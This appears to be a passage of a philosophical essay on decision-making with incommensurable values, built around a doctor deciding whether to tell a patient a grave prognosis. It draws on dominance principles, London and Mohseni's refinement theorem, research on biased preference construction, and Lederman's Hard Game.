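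In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a "genuine and distinct" respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. They use this definition to defend *Strong Pareto*, the principle that if one thing is better than another along some dimension and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. The doctor relies on this principle when concluding that an act that is better on every value is the better act.

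Critics of the principle include Chang, who argues that one life could have more pleasure than another, be identical in all other respects, and still be worse because it is unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz illustrate the case with two lives, the first scoring 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the second scoring 100 and 50. They answer that if balance matters in itself, it is a further dimension and belongs on the list. If a life's balance score is, for illustration, −2 times the gap between its other two scores, the lives score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and the second is no longer at least as good in every respect. If balance isn't a dimension, they see no reason to think that the second life is worse.

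Hedden and Muñoz treat cases of "too much of a good thing" similarly. If courage means willingness to take risks, more of it improves a person only up to a point, beyond which it becomes recklessness. They conclude that the real dimension is closeness to the right amount. The same problem arises if the doctor scores honesty by the number of facts disclosed, because beyond some point more statistics leave the patient understanding less.

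The two parts of compassion may not be separate dimensions of value. Hedden and Muñoz distinguish such dimensions from mere characteristics of the thing valued. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can still describe pleasures by their length and intensity, but on this view a short, intense pleasure and a long, mild one are good in the same way and can substitute for each other. If compassion only means reducing the patient's total suffering, suffering today and suffering next month might be interchangeable in the same way. How much total suffering each act causes would then be a question of fact, though a hard one, and the doctor would have no reason to split compassion by date.

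Hedden and Muñoz also give a sign that two dimensions are distinct: one can regret something about choosing an option even though it wasn't worse overall. The doctor's case seems to show this sign. A doctor who tells the patient, and sees the family gather round over the following weeks, may still regret the fright of that first evening, because the later support doesn't undo it. This suggests that the split is real, and that the doctor was relying on equal weights without having justified them.

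Their definition is a problem for someone without weights, however. Under it, whether balance belongs on the list depends partly on whether unbalanced lives are worse overall, and the doctor turned to dominance because no overall judgement was available. The problem is less serious for simple comparisons. The doctor can imagine two conversations that differ only in that one includes more statistics, and ask which is better. This requires no view about how to weigh honesty against compassion, but it tests only the features the doctor thinks of testing.

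The split raises a further problem if the doctor can't say how the parts of compassion trade off, because telling and withholding are then incommensurable even on compassion alone. Telling is more honest and isn't *worse* on compassion, but that doesn't establish that it is better overall. The inference relies on a principle that Hedden and Muñoz call *Super-Strong Pareto*, which they show leads to a cycle. Suppose three people could each live as a philosophy professor or as a journalist, and the two lives are incommensurable. As with Raz's careers, a slight improvement to either life doesn't change that.

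| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | journalist | improved professor | professor |
| Person 2 | professor | journalist | improved professor |
| Person 3 | improved professor | professor | journalist |

Option A is better than B for the third person and incommensurable with it for the other two, so A ranks above B under the principle. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C because of the first person, and C ranks above A because of the second. These rankings form a circle, so Hedden and Muñoz reject the principle. They keep Strong Pareto, which requires the winning option to be *at least as good* on every dimension. A doctor who can't rank the acts on compassion can't claim that telling is at least as compassionate.

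### What people leave off the list

Dominance is also less reliable when the list of dimensions is incomplete, and people are poor at listing what they care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then showed the students a longer master list and asked them to tick the objectives relevant to them. The students matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had written, and any ticked objective without a match counted as missed.

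In the first study, 62 students who had recently chosen a business school gave usable answers about that choice. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives from a master list of 28, but had come up with only 6.0 of these themselves. When they ranked their objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. Bond and colleagues worried that students might inflate the importance of objectives they had just written, so in the second study they waited a week before asking 70 executive students for rankings. This time 35% had missed their most important objective.

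More thinking time didn't solve the problem. In the third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still listed, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

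A longer list makes it easy to tick things, so these figures may overstate how much people forget. However, Bond and colleagues included two comparison items in the third study's ratings. An objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, averaged 2.9, and one that only five had ticked averaged 4.7, so the students weren't rating everything highly. The matching also probably erred in the students' favour. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

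A more important limitation here is that Bond and colleagues didn't separate ends from means. A student might want to learn only in order to earn more, and "increase my knowledge" would then be a means to a higher salary. It shouldn't count as a separate dimension in a dominance test, because it isn't a distinct way for an option to be good. The students' lists therefore left out relevant considerations, but not necessarily that many values. Still, missing even one value can make a finding of dominance mistaken. If the doctor has overlooked the patient's wish to protect a daughter who is about to sit her exams, the act that is better on honesty and compassion may be worse on something the patient cares about more.

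People also miss options. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, ran five studies of decisions that mattered personally to their participants. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set wasn't obvious, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. The other four tested ways of using objectives as prompts, which increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives people created. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* adds that prompting with objectives can make up for a lack of experience in some decisions.

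This gives the doctor a reason to split compassion even though splitting can't create a winner on its own. "Be more compassionate" suggests little. "Spare the patient distress tonight" might suggest holding the conversation in the morning, when the patient's sister can stay for the day, and "make sure of support later" might suggest booking a second visit before the first one ends. To beat withholding on all three dimensions, a way of telling would still need to score 9 for sparing distress, which seems a lot to ask of any conversation about a grave prognosis. (More dimensions generally make a winner harder to find.)

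### Discovery or rationalisation?

In a chapter of Klein and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993), the psychologist Henry Montgomery gives a less flattering account of how people redescribe their options and goals until one option wins. According to Montgomery, people screen their options, settle on a promising one, and test whether it dominates the others. If it doesn't, they restructure the decision until it does. They may play down its drawbacks, exaggerate its advantages, or merge several attributes into one. For example, someone might merge distress now and support later into "compassion".

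To the person choosing, the process Montgomery describes might feel exactly like the one London and Mohseni recommend. Both end with an option that is at least as good as the others in every respect. In Montgomery's account, though, the person already has a favourite before the restructuring makes one option dominant.

There is good evidence that people evaluate information in favour of the option they already prefer. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave participants a prior reason to prefer one of two options and found that they interpreted new information in its favour. Participants who began without a preference did the same once they started to lean one way. Both effects were larger than the well-known tendency to see an option as better after choosing it. In *Predecisional Distortion of Product Information*, consumers learned about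 two hypothetical brands one attribute at a time and distorted each new attribute to support whichever brand they were leaning towards, even when they didn't have to choose between them.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that people's values shift as well. They offered participants two jobs that differed on several attributes, and measured how much the participants valued those attributes before, during and after the choice. As participants moved towards a decision, they came to place more value on the attributes of the job they would choose and less on those of the other job. In one experiment, a single attribute that strongly favoured one job set off the shift, but the shift also occurred in another experiment without such an attribute.

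Some of this could be honest reflection. A person who thinks harder about two jobs may learn that a short commute matters more to them than they thought, and choose accordingly. But reflection doesn't easily explain the experiment with the decisive attribute. Learning that one job is in a much better location is no reason to think that its other attributes matter more. The participants' values seem to have moved to make the decision more comfortable.

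None of these experiments involved a choice between moral values, and they don't show that doctors specify honesty to suit themselves. But the doctor's scores look at least as easy to distort as ratings of a brand or a commute, since nobody can check a 7 for compassion against the facts. A small distortion is also enough to change the result, because telling in private scored only one point higher on compassion than withholding did.

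### Checks on the doctor's scores

*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people with a preference still looked for a balance of favourable and unfavourable information before choosing, but were biased when they evaluated it. So a doctor who favours telling can probably be trusted to look for new ways of both telling and withholding, and should take more care to guard against bias when scoring them.

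One safeguard is to settle the scores before anyone knows which act will come out ahead. Before thinking of any new variants, the doctor could write down what would earn an 8 for honesty, and which parts of compassion count and how. Two colleagues could then score descriptions of all the acts, one for honesty only and the other for compassion only, without seeing each other's numbers or knowing the doctor's preference. The brand experiments show that people readily form favourites, but it is harder for a scorer to favour an overall winner after seeing only half of the scores.

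Ordinary accountability may not be enough to prevent people from distorting information. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, researchers told some professionals that they would have to answer for their decisions, as in a supervisor's review. This reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople and not at all among auditors, although auditors distorted less to begin with. A doctor who expects to explain the decision to a senior colleague may prepare a better explanation without distorting the information any less.

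Completeness needs a separate check, because careful scoring can't reveal a missing dimension. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* that people listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. The doctor could consider the patient's body, family, work and faith in turn, and ask a nurse who knows the patient to do the same separately. Better still, the doctor could ask the patient, in general terms, what matters most to them about their care.

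If the doctor has specified a norm, the new version should apply to every act on the list and to past patients. A useful test is whether the doctor would have accepted it if it had favoured the other act. "Never leave a patient with a false belief that matters to their decisions" does fairly well, since a doctor could endorse it without knowing which act it would favour. "Tell patients what they can bear to hear" does badly, because it is hard to see why anyone would adopt it except to avoid telling patients the truth.

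It also helps to record what changed when one act came out best. If the old acts kept their scores and a new way of telling the patient beat them, the doctor has probably found a better option. If only the scores changed, the doctor should be able to justify each change without mentioning the act it helped.

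## Testing whether one act is best on every value

Once the doctor has a list of acts and a score for each on every value, testing for dominance is easy. It is harder to know how often to expect an act that dominates the others. London and Mohseni's theorem establishes only that finding one is possible.

### The dilemma theorem

London and Mohseni consider an agent with two values and two acts, where each act is better on one of the values. Telling and withholding fit this description. The agent splits one act, here telling, into two variants without yet knowing how they will score. The Refinement Reflection Principle applies to each value separately, so the doctor must expect the variants of telling to average 8 for honesty and 4 for compassion. The theorem is number 9 in the later version of the paper:

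*If the agent's uncertainty includes cases in which one variant dominates all the other available acts, then there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal such a variant and resolve the dilemma.*

"Includes" has a technical meaning here. A combination of scores is in the *support* of the agent's uncertainty if the agent gives positive probability to every region around it, however small. The proof then takes four steps:

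1. Let the two variants score h₁ and h₂ for honesty and c₁ and c₂ for compassion. The first variant wins if h₁ is at least as high as h₂ and withholding's 3, and c₁ is at least as high as c₂ and withholding's 6, with a strict improvement on at least one value. The second variant wins if the same holds with the subscripts swapped.
2. By assumption, the support contains some combination of these four scores in which one variant wins.
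3. Scores can vary continuously, so the same variant also wins in nearby combinations. These form a region around a point in the support, and the agent gives that region positive probability.
4. In that region the winning variant dominates the alternatives, so the agent can choose it without knowing the weights.

Step 3 requires a slightly stronger assumption than the theorem states. Suppose the doctor thinks a variant's compassion score could be anything up to 6. A variant that scored exactly 6 would match withholding on compassion and could beat it on honesty, so it could dominate. But if scores vary continuously, a score of exactly 6 has probability zero, and a variant with any lower score is worse than withholding on compassion. The proof works if the support includes a case in which one variant is strictly better than every alternative on both values.

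### Three ways to split the act of telling

The table gives three possible refinements of telling, again with invented scores. In each, the doctor was equally likely to use either variant, and the two variants' scores average (8, 4), the score of the coarse act.

| Variants of telling | Comparison with withholding, (3, 6) | Acts left to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 7) and (7, 1) | (9, 7) is better on both values | (9, 7) |
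| (9, 1) and (7, 7) | (7, 7) is better on both values | (9, 1) and (7, 7) |
| (10, 3) and (6, 5) | Neither is better on both values | (10, 3), (6, 5) and (3, 6) |

Suppose the doctor could either tell the patient in private, with time for questions (9, 7), or read out survival statistics in a corridor (7, 1). The private conversation is better on each value than both the corridor reading and withholding, so the doctor can choose it without weighting the values. London and Mohseni hope for this result.

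Suppose the doctor could either go through the whole scan report at once, scoring (9, 1), or spread the news over two visits, scoring (7, 7). Two visits beat withholding on both values, so the doctor should not withhold. But the full report is more honest and less compassionate than two visits, so the doctor still has to choose between them. If w is the weight on compassion, the full report scores 9 − 8w and two visits score 7, so they tie when w is 1/4.

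Under the theorem, this doesn't resolve the dilemma, because no act beats all the others. But it still helps many doctors a lot. A doctor who had narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.9 could not previously decide between telling and withholding, because the break-even weight of 5/7 (about 0.71) falls within that range. They can now choose two visits, which score highest at every weight in the range. Even a doctor who refuses to weigh the values has learned that they should tell the patient. London and Mohseni's criterion therefore leaves out some of what refinement can achieve.

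The variants (10, 3) and (6, 5) are less helpful. Both are more honest than withholding but less compassionate, so a doctor with no weights now has to choose among three acts instead of two. The split can still help a doctor who knows w. The best act is (10, 3) if w is below 2/3, (6, 5) if w is between 2/3 and 3/4, and withholding if w is higher. At w = 0.73, for example, the doctor would have withheld before the split but should now choose (6, 5). Refinement can therefore improve the best option for an agent who knows the weight while leaving an agent without weights more undecided.

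To win, a variant of telling must be at least as good as the other variant on each value, so it can't score below the average of (8, 4) on either value. It must also score at least 6 for compassion to match withholding. If the two variants are equally likely and the average for compassion stays at 4, the other variant can score at most 2 for compassion.

The winner also can't be something the doctor was already very likely to do. If the doctor would have used it with probability q, it contributes at least 6q to the average compassion score of 4, so q can't be more than 2/3 on a scale that starts at 0. This limit is not absolute, because the Refinement Reflection Principle fixes only the *expected* average, and the actual average may be higher than 4.

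### A condition about what the agent thinks possible

The condition in London and Mohseni's theorem, which they call mild, concerns what the agent thinks possible, and the probability in the conclusion is the agent's own. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that an agent who has not ruled out finding a winner gives some probability to finding one. That probability could be one in two or one in a million, and it could be mistaken. A doctor who overestimates their bedside manner can satisfy the condition even if none of the ways to tell this patient would score 6 for compassion.

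Refinement can help even though, under the Refinement Reflection Principle, the doctor can't expect it to raise telling's average of 4 for compassion. London and Mohseni point out that refinement acts as a *mean-preserving spread*, which moves scores apart without changing their expected average. One variant can then score above average on both values at once, as (9, 7) does. The theorem shows that a rational agent can hope for such a result without expecting its values or its acts to improve on average.

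How mild the condition is depends on what the agent already knows. In an earlier version of the paper, London and Mohseni define refinement uncertainty so that the agent gives positive probability to every region of possible scores. The condition then holds automatically, because some of those regions contain winners. But agents often know that certain combinations of scores can't occur.

Suppose a doctor has one free hour and two frightened patients, and treats the care of each patient as a separate value. Every extra minute helps the patient who gets it. If the doctor uses the whole hour, giving one patient more time means giving the other less, so no division is better than another for one patient without being worse for the other. Describing "divide the hour" down to the minute would only give the doctor a longer list of undominated acts. Since the doctor knows this in advance, the support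 contains no winning case and the theorem doesn't apply.

London and Mohseni acknowledge a similar exception in their work on games. In chess or poker, one player's gain equals the other's loss even after a player discovers a new move. They expect such conflicts to be less common in markets, diplomacy and evolution.

Many budgets are probably less rigid than they look. Suppose a doctor has an hour for two patients, and the second has one question that takes fifteen minutes to answer and would gain nothing from more time. A split of 45 and 15 minutes is then better for the first patient than an even split, and just as good for the second. But real fixed budgets are common in medicine. One donor kidney can't go to two people, and describing the transplant in more detail won't change that. It would be more accurate to call the condition mild when the agent knows little about how its values constrain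 each other.

The earlier version of the theorem assumes that the agent's uncertainty about one value is independent of its uncertainty about the other. If the doctor thinks an honesty score and a compassion score are each possible, the doctor must then allow that they could occur together. This gives absurd results for the two patients, since either could get the full hour but not both, and an agent with independent uncertainty would have to allow that both might. The later version drops the assumption, so it applies more widely. But the doctor can no longer check the condition one value at a time, and has to ask whether the same act could score high on both.

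### How often to expect a winner

The theorem doesn't show how often a dominating act exists, but simple calculations give rough estimates for idealized cases. Nobody has measured how often doctors find one.

Suppose the doctor scores k variants on d values, with no ties. Assume that every variant is equally likely to rank first on each value, and that its rank on one value gives no information about its rank on another. The probability that a particular variant ranks first is then 1/k on one value and (1/k)^d on all of them. Any of the k variants could rank first on every value, so the probability that one of them does is k × (1/k)^d, or k^(1−d).

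Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, study the same problem for random points. They also give a way to calculate how many points on average remain undominated, meaning that no other point beats them on every dimension. For small numbers of variants the results are:

| Variants | Chance of a winner, two values | Chance of a winner, three values | Average number undominated, two values | Average number undominated, three values |
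|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

A longer list therefore makes a single winner less likely, because the winner has more rivals to beat. The same holds if the doctor thinks of variants one at a time. The k-th variant beats all the earlier ones on all d values with probability (1/k)^d. If the doctor kept thinking of variants forever, we can add up these probabilities from the second variant onward to find how many times we would expect a new variant to beat all its predecessors. The total is only 0.64 with two values and 0.2 with three.

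Eliminating some acts is much more common than finding one that is best on every value. With ten variants and two values, about seven variants are dominated on average, but the chance that a single variant beats the rest on both values is only one in ten. Longer lists don't add many undominated acts. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) cites the standard result that, for large n, the average number of undominated points among n grows like (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where d is the number of values. With two values this is log n, and a hundred variants leave only about five undominated.

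The number of values matters much more. With ten values, the chance that a given variant beats another on all of them is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten variants make 90 such comparisons, counting each pair in both directions, so the chance that any variant beats any other on every value is at most 90/1,024, or about 9%, and the doctor will probably not be able to eliminate anything. Ilienko and Jin prove that for a large number of variants, n, there is probably nothing to eliminate once the number of values is well above twice the base-2 logarithm of n. For a hundred variants, that threshold is about 13 values.

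This is a problem for anyone who follows the advice to list all their values. In a study by Bond and colleagues, business students ticked more than 13 objectives on average. Many of these were probably only means to other objectives, and related objectives tend to favour the same options, so dominance should be more common in real choices than the calculation suggests. But a doctor who has split compassion into finer values, added the patient's family and faith, and counted honesty towards the relatives separately should still not expect one act to be best on every value.

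A way of telling can be better than withholding on every value without being better than the other ways of telling on every value. Listing more ways of telling makes it more likely that at least one is better than withholding on every value, which is enough to rule out withholding. Suppose each way has a 5% chance of this, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty, it is about 64%.

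40% is probably too high for ten ideas from the same doctor, because they are likely to resemble each other and so succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or all ten fail, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5%. That chance can't exceed 50%, the sum of ten 5% chances, however the ideas are related.

Thinking of more ways to tell the patient therefore makes it more likely that the doctor can reject withholding, but less likely that one way of telling is better than all the others. Whether this helps depends on which question the doctor finds difficult. If it is whether to tell the patient at all, ending up with three good ways to do so is a success, even though the doctor still has to pick one.

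### Values that pull against each other

The calculations so far assume that a variant's honesty is independent of its compassion. In a real dilemma, the more honest variants are often less compassionate, which is usually why the choice was hard.

For two variants there is an exact formula. Suppose the doctor's uncertainty about their scores follows a normal distribution, with the same correlation r between honesty and compassion for both variants, and that learning one variant's scores reveals nothing about the other's. One variant beats the other if it is ahead on both values, and the probability that one of them does so is

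1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With no correlation, the chance that one act is best on both values is 1/2, as before. It rises to 2/3 if r is 0.5 and falls to 1/3 if r is −0.5. At r = −0.9 it is about 14%, and at r = −1 it is zero. For the doctor dividing an hour between two patients, r is −1, because every gain for one patient comes with a loss for the other.

Negative correlation does more damage when there are many variants. Hwang and Tsai compare points spread evenly over a square, where the two coordinates are independent, with points spread evenly over a triangle. To apply the triangle to the doctor, suppose that a variant can have any pair of scores that add up to no more than 10. A very honest variant then has little room for compassion, and the correlation between the scores is −0.5. Their formulas imply the following:

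| | Independent scores | Scores that total at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a winner among 2 variants | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of a winner among 10 variants | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| Average number undominated among 100 variants | about 5 | about 17 |

The chance for ten variants falls so sharply because even the best-placed variant in the triangle, (5, 5), beats only those with both scores below 5, which make up half the triangle. If the scores were independent, a variant close to (10, 10) could beat nearly all the others.

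The correlation between honesty and compassion depends on which features of the conversation the doctor varies. If the doctor considers only how bluntly to state the prognosis, blunter variants will tend to be more honest and less compassionate, so one variant is unlikely to be best on both values. Changing the setting can improve both. A patient who has time to ask questions will probably understand more and feel less alone, and the same may be true if her sister is there to take notes. The doctor is therefore more likely to find an act that is best on both values by varying the timing, place, company and preparation than by adjusting how much to reveal.

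### The limit of what is possible

By refining its description of the acts, an agent can only find acts that were already available. In London and Mohseni's model, the full set of acts stays fixed as the description becomes finer, and it already includes any acts the agent finds by splitting the catch-all.

If the full set contains no winner, no description will produce one. Suppose that with this patient, on this day, no way of handling the conversation can score more than 13 for honesty and compassion combined. An act that beats both of the original acts needs at least 8 for honesty and 6 for compassion, a total of 14. The doctor could think about it all week without finding one. To get past the limit, the doctor would have to change the situation, for example by finding an interpreter or persuading a colleague to cover the ward for an hour. Those changes add new acts instead of describing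 the old ones better. (Looking for an interpreter may itself be an act the doctor had overlooked, in which case refinement could still help by bringing it to mind.)

The limit is stricter if the act must be the best of everything the doctor could do, because it must then be as honest as the most honest possible act and as compassionate as the most compassionate one. If the most honest act scores (10, 3) for honesty and compassion, and the most compassionate scores (3, 9), the best act would have to score (10, 9). Most hard choices probably have no such act. When the doctor does find an act that is best on both values, it is usually because the list doesn't yet include both the most honest and the most compassionate acts possible.

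This is easy to miss because the theorem compares the variants of telling with a single coarse act of withholding. Withholding also has variants. The doctor could say nothing about the prognosis but sit with the patient through the evening, which scores (3, 9), or brush off her questions and leave, which scores (3, 3). If these are equally likely, their average is (3, 6), the original score for withholding.

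Telling in private, at (9, 7), scored higher than withholding on both values. But it is two points less compassionate than sitting with the patient and saying nothing, so the doctor again has to choose between honesty and compassion. Telling came out ahead earlier because the doctor compared a carefully chosen way of telling with an average way of withholding. For a fair test, the doctor has to look just as hard for good ways of withholding, and ask colleagues who would favour it for suggestions, before concluding that telling is better on every value.

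## Checking whether the winning act wins only on average

A variant is more specific than the act it came from, but its description still covers different possible outcomes, so its score on each value is an average over them. For example, if the act is "Tell the patient in private, with time for questions", she might ask to be left alone, or she might ring her sister and start to plan. An act can therefore have the best average on every value and still turn out worse than another act on one of them.

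Telling in private scored (9, 7) for honesty and compassion, against (3, 6) for withholding. Suppose the score for telling is the average of two equally likely outcomes. In one, the patient understands everything but is overwhelmed (10, 4). In the other, she takes in slightly less but feels well supported (8, 10). If she is overwhelmed, telling would be less compassionate than withholding. Most people would accept that risk, since the other outcome is much better than withholding on both values.

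Now suppose that none of the winning act's possible outcomes is better on both values. The doctor can't reach the patient until tomorrow, and the patient has agreed that her sister may hear the results. The doctor can say nothing today, which scores (3, 6) for honesty and compassion (all scores here are invented), or let the sister pass on the news. The sister might state the prognosis bluntly, (9, 4), or say that everything will be fine, (1, 10). If these are equally likely, leaving it to the sister scores (5, 7) on average, which is better than saying nothing on both values. But bluntness is less compassionate than saying nothing, and false reassurance is less honest, so a doctor without weights may not prefer either one to saying nothing. It isn't obvious that the doctor should then prefer a coin toss between them.

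### The Hard Game

Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, studies this problem through Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She always wants more of each, but she can't rank some trades between them. For example, she has no preference for or against giving up two marbles for four matchsticks. She isn't indifferent either, because adding a fifth matchstick wouldn't make her prefer the trade. The same is true of giving up two matchsticks for four marbles.

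Lederman then offers her the *Hard Game*. A fair coin decides which of the two trades she makes, with the results written as (matchsticks, marbles):

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Game | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Keep what she has | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Mira values each extra marble as much as the one before, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. On average the game gives her one more of each, and she would prefer a free marble and a free matchstick to nothing. According to the principle Lederman calls *Expectationalism*, she must then prefer the game too, because if she prefers a guaranteed bundle to what she has, she must also prefer any game that gives that bundle on average.

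*Negative Dominance* implies the opposite. It allows Mira to prefer one game to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. She doesn't care about coin tosses as such, so a preference for a game has to come from its prizes. She doesn't prefer either prize of the Hard Game to what she has, so she shouldn't prefer playing it.

Lederman initially sympathizes with Negative Dominance. If Mira could choose freely between the two trades and keeping what she has, she would be unable to decide. It would be strange if letting a coin choose between the trades gave her a clear preference. Games with the same average can also differ in important ways. A game that gave her (4, 4) on heads and (−2, −2) on tails would average (1, 1), as the Hard Game does, but it would offer a chance of gaining on both counts. In the Hard Game, she is certain to lose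 some of one thing she loves.

### An argument for playing

Lederman shows that two principles weaker than Expectationalism also lead to a preference for the Hard Game, so rejecting Expectationalism is not enough to avoid that preference.

*Unidimensional Expectations* applies only to games whose prizes differ in marbles alone or in matchsticks alone. It requires Mira to be indifferent between such a game and its average, which is more or less what it means to value marbles evenly and be neutral about risk. *Independence* is a standard principle of decision theory. If Mira finds game A at least as good as game B, she must also find "a 50% chance of A, otherwise C" at least as good as "a 50% chance of B, otherwise C", and the reverse must hold as well. The same applies to any other probability above zero. The argument then runs:

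1. Winning or losing four matchsticks on a coin toss averages to no change, so Mira is indifferent between that game and what she has. The same is true of winning or losing four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Improve two of those prizes. Where she would have lost four matchsticks, she now also gains four marbles, and where she would have lost four marbles, she now also gains four matchsticks. The die now gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4), and she prefers it to what she has.
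4. Two of the new prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), both include four marbles. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of each is as good to her as (−2, 4) for certain. Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2) for certain.
5. By Independence, she can replace each pair with its certain equivalent. The improved die is therefore as good to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.
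6. She prefers the improved die to what she has, so she must prefer the Hard Game as well.

No step averages a gain in marbles against a loss in matchsticks, but the conclusion still violates Negative Dominance. Anyone who accepts preferences like Mira's must reject at least one of the three principles.

The conflict doesn't depend much on Mira's peculiarities. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves versions of it for people who care less about each additional marble, people who dislike risk, and people who can settle some trades between marbles and matchsticks but not all. There is also a version about what is better for a person, with achievement and happiness in place of matchsticks and marbles. The same conflict arises for honesty and compassion.

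### Which principle to give up

Someone who keeps Independence can use a well-developed theory in which an agent has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility on all of them. Lederman worries that Mira would then have to prefer the Hard Game because of some feature of the game as a whole, since neither prize explains the preference. If "better" is merely vague, a natural candidate for this feature is that the game is definitely better than what she has, even though neither prize is definitely better. People who follow Raz can't give this explanation, because they think nothing more precise lies behind the gap.

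Dropping Independence instead also leaves a workable theory. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with valuing a game at its average whenever Mira can rank all its prizes against one another. She would then value the game with prizes (4, 4) and (−2, −2) at (1, 1), but wouldn't value the Hard Game that way. However, this theory doesn't explain why Independence should fail. The familiar objections to Independence come from people who dislike risk, and Mira doesn't.

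A more drastic response is to conclude that rational people never have gaps in their preferences. Lederman thinks the puzzle is only weak evidence for this, because facts about which gambles are better may be a poor guide to which lives or outcomes are better.

*Of marbles and matchsticks* ends without choosing between these responses. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) disagree about how to respond to a related case. They imagine two people who could each live as an artist or a banker, where neither life is better. In one lottery, a coin decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, which seems to make it better overall, but none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. In a note, they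 report that Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, Tarsney rejects the principle that better prospects for each person make a lottery better, and Spears concludes that there are no such gaps in value.

The artist and banker case challenges Negative Dominance more than the doctor's case does. Each person has an interest in their own prospects, and the second lottery gives them better ones. Honesty and compassion have no interests, and a higher average for honesty is good only because of what it means for the patient.

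### What rearranging the outcomes can show

A separate argument often comes up in this debate, and it supports less than it may seem to. Caspar Hare discovered a puzzle, now called *opaque sweetening*, which Rabinowicz (2022), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, illustrates with holidays. Trips to the Galápagos and to Peru are incommensurable, and a small discount on either doesn't change that. A fair coin decides where each of two packages takes you:

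| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted package | Galápagos, discounted | Peru, discounted |
| Full-price package | Peru | Galápagos |

Whichever way the coin lands, the discounted package takes you somewhere no better than the full-price package would have. *Complementary Dominance* is the principle that one act isn't better than another if its outcome is better in no state of the world. It implies that the discounted package isn't better.

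Rabinowicz rejects this. Since heads and tails are equally likely, swapping the full-price package's two destinations doesn't change its value. After the swap, the discounted package offers the same destination for less money however the coin lands, so it is better than the swapped package and therefore better than the original full-price package.

Rabinowicz also explains why comparing the packages one state at a time is misleading. Suppose someone ranks the trips in the order discounted Galápagos, Galápagos, discounted Peru, Peru. On heads, the discounted package gives them their first choice instead of their fourth. On tails it gives them their third instead of their second, which is a smaller loss. Every complete ranking that puts each discounted trip above its full-price version favours the discounted package in this way. (Rabinowicz extends the argument to many incomplete rankings,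 but admits to having no solution if the outcomes are so different that any ranking of them would be a mistake, as perhaps with the painful deaths of one's mother and one's father.)

This is a good argument against Complementary Dominance, but it doesn't show that Mira should play the Hard Game. As Lederman points out, Negative Dominance allows a preference for the discounted package because a discounted trip to Peru is better than a full-price one, even though the two never occur on the same side of the coin. In the Hard Game, by contrast, Mira prefers neither prize to what she has, even if heads and tails are swapped.

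### The job offer

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue directly against Negative Dominance. In their example, a new employer offers you a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a mystery package, which is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is $10,000 and five days less than the first offer. If you value money and holidays evenly, you would presumably prefer the first offer. Yet you might not prefer it to either possible package, which would violate Negative Dominance.

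Francis and Gustafsson think that this preference makes perfect sense. You care about money and time off, and the plain offer does better on both. To follow Negative Dominance, you would also have to care about how the packages rank overall, beyond the money and holidays that determine the ranking. They call this extra concern an "overall-ranking fetish".

The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because the better option is also the certain one. Suppose the plain offer is only $140,000 with 25 days, while the mystery package stays the same. The mystery package is now ahead on average by the same $10,000 and five days. One of its versions brings $60,000 more than the new plain offer with 20 fewer days, and the other brings $40,000 less with 30 more days. The old plain offer differed from the two versions in the same ways. If averages settle the original case, they settle this one too,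 and you should take the coin toss, but that seems much less obvious. People who feel sure only about the original case may simply like knowing what they will get, although Francis and Gustafsson's reasoning supports going by the average in both.

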